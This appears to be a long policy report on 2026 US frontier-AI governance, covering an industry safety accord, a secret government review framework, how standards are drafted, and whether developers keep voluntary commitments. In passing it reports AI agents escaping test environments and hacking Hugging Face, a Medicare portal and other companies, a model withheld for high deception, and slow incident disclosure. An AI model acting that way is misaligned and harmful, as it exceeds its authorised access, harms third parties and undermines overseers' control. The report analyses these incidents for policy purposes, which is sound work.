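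Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the Accord itself commits the companies to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle, but none of the four points mentions this. Either an evaluator who works inside the company or one who visits for a week could satisfy the third point. The promise to embed evaluators therefore appears to come from the separate September statements.

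Sanger compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. Those inspectors work for the agency and report to it. An embedded evaluator has much less protection if the developer pays them and can end their contract. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also come to share the engineers' view of which risks are acceptable. A written right to report serious dangers to an outside body would help with both problems.

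The main advantage of embedded evaluators is speed. One might have seen OpenAI's agents exchanging notes in late May and asked why the tests were continuing. Sanger writes that companies discovered virtually all of the recent cases of misbehaving agents only after the fact, so an outsider present during the work could catch problems sooner than an annual report would.

### The dispute over self-policing

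David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility and called the Accord "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". Sanger agrees that an international agreement would take years. President Xi's visit to Washington in September produced only a plan for American and Chinese experts to talk. The Biden administration needed about 18 months to get Beijing to agree to one sentence on keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

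Flexibility is another argument for the Accord. National Law Review notes that developers know things about their models that regulators may not, and that detailed rules could soon be out of date. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", according to Duball. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law.

Critics answer that the companies' incentives have not changed. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Martin applies the legal test for CFIUS agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. By that test, outsiders will be able to verify that a company has announced a roadmap, but they may not be able to tell whether its controls are effective.

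Martin also argues that a company will move money from capability to safety only if the next dollar earns as much when spent on safety. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to its leaked stock-market filing, so it needs to keep attracting customers with better models. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the people who drafted it knew voluntary promises would not be enough. He said the case for government action is now clearer.

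Martin's argument is compatible with companies sometimes delaying a release. Days before the signing, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding high levels of deception. A release that went badly could have harmed OpenAI more than the delay, especially after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI tested the model and made that decision itself. An outside auditor would be most useful when a company's managers wanted to go ahead despite such a result, but the four points do not give the auditor the power to stop a release or warn the public.

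The Accord could still help if it gives safety staff more authority or brings a problem to the board that managers would have kept to themselves. It may add less at companies that already have these controls. Sanger writes that many executives at the White House lunch were already taking the steps they agreed to, so some could meet every December and January deadline without changing much.

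## Who drafts the standards

The six companies that signed the September accord have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. The United States has a well-tested process for writing technical standards, in which committees work in the open and the government mostly takes part as one member among many. Officials did not use this process for the 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models. Three agencies had 60 days to produce it, three developers commented on a draft, and it is still not public.

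### The usual American route

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards written by private "voluntary consensus" bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own has to explain why. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, requires such a body to have open participation, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus. Consensus requires general agreement but not unanimity, and the committee must consider objections fairly.

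The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits many of these bodies. For safety standards, it usually considers a committee balanced if no single interest, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats.

NIST has little power to command anyone in this system. It supplies measurements, sends staff to committees and brings the parties together. In 2025 it also began writing "zero drafts" on AI testing and documentation, rough first texts that private bodies can take over and revise. NIST says its AI testing centre likewise works with other staff to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards", so companies and their committees do the drafting.

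NIST sometimes writes a document itself, as it did after President Obama ordered a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure in February 2013. It asked the public for information, held five workshops, released a preliminary version for comment in October, and published the final text a year after the order. The framework was voluntary for companies, but in 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use it.

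In 2024 NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to advise on measuring AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements. It is now reorganising into six task groups, on subjects including evaluation and chemical and biological security. New members join on a first-come, first-served basis, which keeps entry simple but does not balance the interests represented.

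### How officials wrote the framework

The 2026 review framework differed from the usual route at almost every stage.

| Stage | Usual consensus route | Review framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the work | A company, agency or other group proposes a standard | Trump ordered the framework on 2 June |
| First draft | A committee with mixed membership | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, working "with AI developers" |
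| Comment | Anyone may object, and the committee considers the objections | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented before the 1 August deadline |
| Approval | The committee votes, and the losers can appeal | The White House declared the text complete |
| Publication | Anyone can read the standard, sometimes for a fee | Officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August |
| Use | Companies adopt it, buyers put it in contracts, or agencies cite it in rules | Developers volunteer their models for review |

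It is unclear which agency led the drafting. The order published by the White House assigns the job jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, listing the Treasury first. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the NSA, CISA, the Defense Department and two White House advisers for the same task, but not the Treasury.

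Reporters also heard different accounts of the 4 August meeting. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, and describes the text as a draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The day before the meeting, a White House official had called the framework complete. If the official was right, Meta and Microsoft could accept or decline the terms but had little chance to change them, whereas their three competitors had already commented.

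### The reasons for secrecy

The White House has given almost no reason for withholding the framework. An official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, which doesn't explain why this document should stay private. Trump's order requires the cyber benchmark to be kept secret but, Axios notes, does not classify the framework. Forlini could not establish whether officials had national security reasons or simply didn't want outside experts' comments.

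Officials may have unstated reasons for secrecy. A foreign intelligence service could use details of how the government stores unreleased models, but officials could redact those details. Officials may also want to change a new process without defending each change in public, though public agencies often revise published guidance.

Smaller and open-weight developers told Nolan that they fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights aren't sure whether they may submit a model. Others see an advantage for companies trying to catch up, since a developer outside the framework faces fewer obstacles before release. An open-weight developer could release its model sooner but then lose a hospital contract because the government hadn't reviewed the model.

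The secrecy has also drawn criticism from people who disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". OpenAI had also wanted more clarity, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines" and a fast path to release, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

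### Commerce loses the lead

The Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, kept it within NIST and gave it a broad role in evaluations and voluntary standards. A year later, Trump's order reduced the department's part in the review framework to consultation through the director of NIST. Ropes & Gray points out that the final decision on coverage went to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body like NIST.

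Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told the press that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA has the best claim to judge hacking skill because its staff attack and defend networks professionally. But its practices are poorly suited to setting standards, because intelligence agencies rarely explain their decisions and outsiders can't easily challenge them.

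The department still had its export controls, so Lutnick was at his most powerful in June, when he acted alone under existing law. His testing centre had been losing directors. In April, the department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports the department's account that it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that Burns was ousted after four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

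Chris Fall, who replaced him, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Axios reported on 20 July, 12 days before the framework was due, that Fall was resigning after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre and still held both jobs in November.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the centre's second renaming followed an order Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The renaming changed less than the departures did. The centre's mandate still includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards, which is an awkward aim to pursue in a committee that works by consensus.

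In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the centre and have them report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the president's science and cyber advisers. CNA, citing The Information, reported that a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could speed up decisions, but it adds to the doubts about the centre's independence.

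### The task force under Jay Clayton

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton leads the task force Trump announced on 4 October, and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and has no background in the technology industry, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (AFP, 2026). AFP adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, continues to advise the president on AI. Nvidia signed the accord, so a company that the task force deals with also has access to the president, to whom the task force reports.

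Clayton's experience at the SEC may be useful because the commission oversees private bodies that write rules for accountants and stockbrokers. He has compared his task to promoting both aviation and safety when aviation was new. The charter calls for addressing threats without overregulation, and Clayton has rejected a pause in building more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

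On 17 October, Clayton said the public wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He was discussing Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports him saying that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He wants a process for reporting such incidents and is considering making it mandatory.

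The accord's signatories are due to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, and if that period began on 4 October, it ends a day later, on 1 February. On that schedule, the companies would finish their own rules before the government had said what it wanted in them. Clayton's team can influence those rules through meetings like the one on 3 December, but neither side has published a draft.

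### Who decides now

By December, several officials and companies held a share of the decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it on paper | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the framework covers | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Whether the director has designated any model |
| Who gets a covered model early | The developer and the government together | Which official speaks for the government |
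| How to run unclassified tests | The Commerce Department's testing centre | How far White House advisers direct its staff |
| Whether to restrict exports of a model | The Commerce Department | What would prompt another order like June's |
| Minimum standards under the accord | The signatories | Whether they will share one set, and whether officials will review it |
| Whether companies must report incidents | Trump or Congress, depending on the legal basis | What the task force will recommend |

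Trump can overrule any of the officials in the table, within the law, so personal access to him is valuable, as the rejected May draft of his order showed. A developer that can't reach him or his advisers has no public procedure to use instead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, which have no obvious defender among the security agencies.

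### Standards drafted by industry

Companies have started writing their own standards. The clearest example is the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with its Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic chose these partners for their work on important software, whereas an accredited standards committee would have to balance developers against customers and critics. The partners still have some reason to disagree with Anthropic, since they run the systems that a jailbroken model might attack.

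The Frontier Model Forum has a longer record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members can compare dangerous findings that they would never publish, and its technical reports give smaller developers free advice. But only companies that build frontier models can join, so a consensus among members shows that a practice is tolerable for large developers without showing whether it is strict enough for everyone else.

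Formal standards bodies offer wider participation but work slowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint AI committee since 2017. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work, and auditors can certify companies against it. A developer could be certified without having decided how well its classifiers must resist jailbreaks or what level of hacking skill in a model is too high.

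An ISO standard often takes about three years to develop. At one late stage, it needs approval from two-thirds of the participating national members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. China's vote counts the same as America's. Developers can release stronger models every few months, so formal committees are better suited to things that change slowly, such as vocabulary, how to document a test, or the format of an auditor's report. They would struggle to keep a numerical threshold for hacking skill up to date, and could hardly discuss the NSA's test tasks in front of Chinese delegates.

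### What developers know

The best argument for letting developers draft the standards is that they know things nobody else does. They see models months before release, hold the logs of failed tests, and know which controls slow their engineers down. Before July, an outside official writing containment rules might not have thought to ask about the shared software service through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

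The government also has too few people who could draft standards without the companies' help. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget, and most experts on frontier models have worked for a developer. Hiring them is one way to bring their expertise into government without letting companies write the rules. If Khanna's account of Burns's removal is right, the administration made such hiring harder by rejecting a qualified director because of his former employer.

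However, some of this knowledge is private only because developers control access. Outsiders with enough access and time can learn a great deal about a model, as government testers showed when they found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The argument is therefore a better reason to consult developers closely than to let them decide what the standard requires.

### What incumbents stand to gain

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. Suppose a security standard costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. The large company's engineers may sincerely consider the standard reasonable, because the company already has the staff and equipment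 to meet it.

Open procedures do not always prevent this. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the code that most American builders follow. Anyone could join the association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting, so the steel companies paid for more than 200 new members to attend. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company being sued was not immune from antitrust law just because the vote followed the association's rules.

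The evidence that developers captured the 2026 framework is mixed. Three of them saw a draft when their rivals did not. Under the reported definition of a covered model, open-weight developers avoid a review but also miss out on its prestige. But some in the industry wanted a 14-day window and got 30 days, and OpenAI asked for clear criteria that officials have not published. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also compete fiercely, which limits how far they can agree on rules that favour one of them. Publishing the draft and the companies' comments would help to settle the question by showing what each company asked for and received.

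Government agencies can distort a standard too. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted for use in encryption. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST advised against using the generator in 2013, after leaked documents raised suspicions that the NSA had planted a back door, and later removed it from the standard. Outside experts could spot the problem because NIST had published the method, but they cannot check the framework in this way.

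### Safeguards that other industries use

ANSI's balance test would change who drafts AI standards. On a safety committee of 12, developers could hold at most four seats, so the accord's six signatories would have to share them. Software companies, hospitals, independent testers and civil-liberties groups could fill some of the other eight. The committee would need money for its poorer members, because a company can pay an engineer to attend for years and most charities can't.

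Accountants deal with the same problem through full-time staff and secure funding. Members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board give up their previous jobs. Since 2002, a compulsory fee on listed companies has paid for most of the board's standard-setting, so a company that dislikes a new rule cannot withhold its share.

Electricity companies offer a closer parallel, because their failures also harm people who never bought their services. After the 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in North America, Congress made grid reliability standards binding. Engineers who know the grid draft the standards through an industry body called NERC, whose voting rules give separate weight to utilities, customers and other groups. A federal commission then approves each standard or sends it back, and can order NERC to write a new one. The AI equivalent of that commission would need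 a statute, technical staff and some independence from the White House.

Officials could adopt a more modest safeguard now by opening the framework to outside review. NIST is giving the public 90 days to comment on its November draft about measuring how much AI helps attackers, a month longer than Trump gave his officials to write the framework. The White House could seek public comment on the unclassified parts of the framework in the same way, and ask experts with security clearances from outside the industry to review the secret tests. The accord's signatories could publish a draft of their minimum standards early enough for customers and smaller rivals to object before January's deadline.

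## Do developers keep voluntary commitments?

The September accord depends on six companies keeping their promises. All except xAI made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023, but they did not have to report how they carried them out, so outsiders have only a patchy record to examine.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each promised to:

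1. test its models for dangerous capabilities, with its own staff and with outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect the weights of unreleased and proprietary models
4. encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits
7. research the risks AI poses to society
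8. use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change

The July 2023 commitment applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a new IBM model could count even if it was weaker than GPT-4. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in 2025 did not cancel them.

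*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the commitments into 30 short extracts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that the answer was yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so companies largely controlled their own scores.

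The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 out of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent (4 points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

Companies did far worse on weight security, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the accord. There were three one-point questions, so the average works out to 8 of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8, out of the 15 available to them, so even these five had published evidence for only about half of what they had promised on protecting weights.

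### Published evidence and actual conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Developers have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so they may have few weights to protect.

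A company can also describe a control very well in public and then run it badly. OpenAI had the best score for its documents up to 2024, but in June 2026 its staff let a test continue after an alert about its agents, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, might have hired outside testers even without the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each point and how this differed from what they would have done anyway. They also want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that it had been met, and different commitments for different kinds of company. The September accord, by contrast, has the same four points for Nvidia, a chip designer, as for Anthropic.

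### Company safety policies

After 2023, companies made many of their promises in their own safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies for their frontier models by February 2025, and four more joined later. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published policies.

In 2025, the non-profit SaferAI scored those 12 policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They measured the quality of the promises, so a company could follow its policy perfectly and still manage its risks poorly.

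Compliance is harder to study because the policies leave room for interpretation. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 and published safety documentation for it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute was largely about whether making a model publicly available counts as releasing it if the developer labels it experimental.

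A company can also change its policy. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

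A serious argument for such conditions is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, which is when this exception weakens a pledge most. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a lead of a few months isn't significant, the revised policy might almost never require Anthropic to pause.

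Anthropic made the change openly and broke no law. But the change showed that the original pledge could guarantee little, because Anthropic was free to rewrite the terms before they required it to pause.

### Delays that no rule required

Developers have also delayed training and releases when nobody could force them to. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. In late September, soon after disclosing that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, it announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

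Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. He attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and said no specific incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and reassigned more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

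These delays cost money and could let a competitor catch up, so they are better evidence of good faith than a published principle. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had caused trouble in public, which suggests that embarrassment contributed. Anthropic acted without a new incident, but it announced its delay 11 days after a stock-market listing that raised $81 billion, when the delay could no longer affect the sale.

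Outsiders can also learn little from the delays about how firmly either company would hold to a promise. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months before the announcement, so in November it was acting at its own discretion and could also choose to resume early.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its own restraint is enough. On 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their recent pauses while calling for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Some companies also want antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development, since competitors who jointly restrict what they produce may break competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push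 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is understandable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competition. Without an exemption, though, each company must decide alone whether it can risk stopping.

### The Australian portal

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government about a break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

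| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes tip-offs from the public |
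| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The minister's staff tell the prime minister's office |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after documenting the break-in, and 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. The agent had retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

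Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and agreed that the breach might not have become known if OpenAI had stayed silent, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, although it had to confirm the flaw first.

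It is hard to say that OpenAI broke a commitment, because its 2023 promise to share information about risks with governments had no deadline and didn't specify which governments. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to come up with a standard "to apply to our voluntary actions", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

By September OpenAI had set itself a deadline of six business days to publicly report incidents that were ready for disclosure, and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, the report would have been due on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48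 hours.

OpenAI improved its practice after a public failure, and it told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. But officials learned of the Medicare break-in only because the company searched its own logs and chose to write to them. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50,000 terabytes of data for similar incidents. No outsider could have done this without access to the logs.

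### What makes a promise hold

A company may keep a promise because breaking it would hurt the company. That harm can come from several sources, most of which respond to something other than the broken promise itself.

| Pressure | Who acts | What they need to show | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, employees, investors | Nothing formal, but they have to find out | Lost sales, departures, a lower share price |
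| Government contracts | The agency that buys the product | A breach of the contract's terms | Losing the contract; triple damages for knowingly false claims |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no hearing beforehand | Loss of foreign customers; fines or prison for defying an order |
| Consumer-protection law | The FTC and state attorneys general | Usually a misleading statement or an unfair practice | Court orders, civil penalties, sometimes damages |
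| Private lawsuits | Injured people, businesses, shareholders | Harm that the company caused, or a false statement to investors | Damages |

#### Reputation

People can punish a company only for what they know about, so a company that searches its logs and reports what it finds may look worse than one that never searches. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion a week before OpenAI took responsibility for it. KTVU reports that, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Anthropic found three cases of its own by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

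Public opinion still matters to companies that need customers, political support and investors. In a recent AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Employees can apply pressure earlier because they see problems before the public does. For example, the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra did so before anyone outside OpenAI could have known how it behaved.

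#### Government contracts

A buyer could make a vague commitment enforceable by writing it into a contract. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid may owe three times what the government lost, and an employee who reports the lie can receive a share of the money recovered. California already has a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state, and the law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that standards written for one purpose can shape expectations across the whole market.

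Buyers do not always want more caution. Anthropic lost government business in a dispute with the Pentagon because it kept its limits on military use. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer keeping its own commitment when doing so hurt its business.

#### Export controls

The Commerce Department can act faster than any other body in the table, as the June order showed. Anyone who wilfully defies an export order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

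This threat gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with officials but only a weak reason to keep any specific commitment. Officials could send a letter about a jailbreak to a company that had met every deadline in the accord, and they might not act against one that had missed them all if they were worried about something else.

#### The FTC inquiry

Consumer-protection law applies more directly to what companies say. The FTC began looking into AI companies in the summer, and an official confirmed this on 30 September. The inquiry covers unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

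In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each about 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

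The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI became public, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). To prove deception, the commission would have to show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material to the consumer's decision. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out this test, which the commission applied to AI in a draft policy in July.

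If a developer announced that two people must approve every copy of its weights when one engineer could make a copy alone, the FTC would still have to show that the false statement mattered to customers. A bank that uses the model for confidential work might have chosen another supplier had it known, but someone who uses it to plan meals probably wouldn't have cared. The accord's looser wording would be even harder to challenge.

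The commission can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement. It has used this broad authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests carry out harmful hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

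The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually responds to a first offence by ordering the company to change its practices. Each later breach of that order can cost the company more than $50,000. But enforcement depends on who runs the commission, so an order against a developer may not outlast the next election. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote product reviews, although Rytr had not asked it to. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had opposed the original case.

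#### State attorneys general

States can act even when the federal government does not. On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and vulnerable adults to harm, and some also cite reported cybersecurity incidents. The states want civil penalties and court orders to stop misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

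In addition to their demands about advertising, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company shows that those models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A judge might find it easier to rule on a marketing claim than to decide whether a model is aligned. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

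More cases are likely. Eleven new attorneys general take office in January, and several promised during their campaigns to act on AI, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The law firm also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep those commitments consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice is sensible, but it points to a weakness in relying on laws against false statements. It is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague promise or none.

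#### Private lawsuits

OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits, including claims that ChatGPT helped users plan violence. These plaintiffs must show that the company's conduct caused their injuries. They usually can't sue just because a company broke a promise to the White House, since they had no agreement with the company on that point.

A voluntary commitment could still affect such a case. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and it can judge that partly by what similar companies do. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become the standard of care. If five developers kept their test agents off the internet and a sixth did not, a business hacked by the sixth company's agents could cite the other five as evidence that the sixth did not take reasonable care.

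Anthropic listed its shares in November, so its shareholders may also be able to sue if the company misled them about its safety practices and the share price fell when the truth came out. OpenAI is preparing its own listing and would then face the same risk.

### Whether the 2026 arrangements are voluntary

Trump's June order disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models, and ten days later Lutnick imposed one on Anthropic under a different law. Before Lutnick's directive, Ropes & Gray had read the disclaimer as support for the administration's stated commitment to a voluntary approach. Any developer could reasonably have read it the same way.

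Some evidence supports Adam Thierer's view that the review framework is a de facto licensing regime. OpenAI disliked the request to limit GPT-5.6 but complied two weeks after the export order, and an executive would not have needed an explicit threat to connect the two.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Lutnick acted because of a reported jailbreak, and the framework that Anthropic might have declined to join did not exist until August. Officials also cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks even though OpenAI had publicly criticised the process.

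The criticism that these arrangements are voluntary in name only is strongest for the promises Anthropic made in June, because the government was blocking two of its products at the time. It is weakest for the accord, since Microsoft has suffered no known penalty for not signing it.

The review framework is harder to classify. No company is publicly known to have refused to submit a model close to the threshold, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. A developer that does take part has little control over the result. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models before officials make the final decision.

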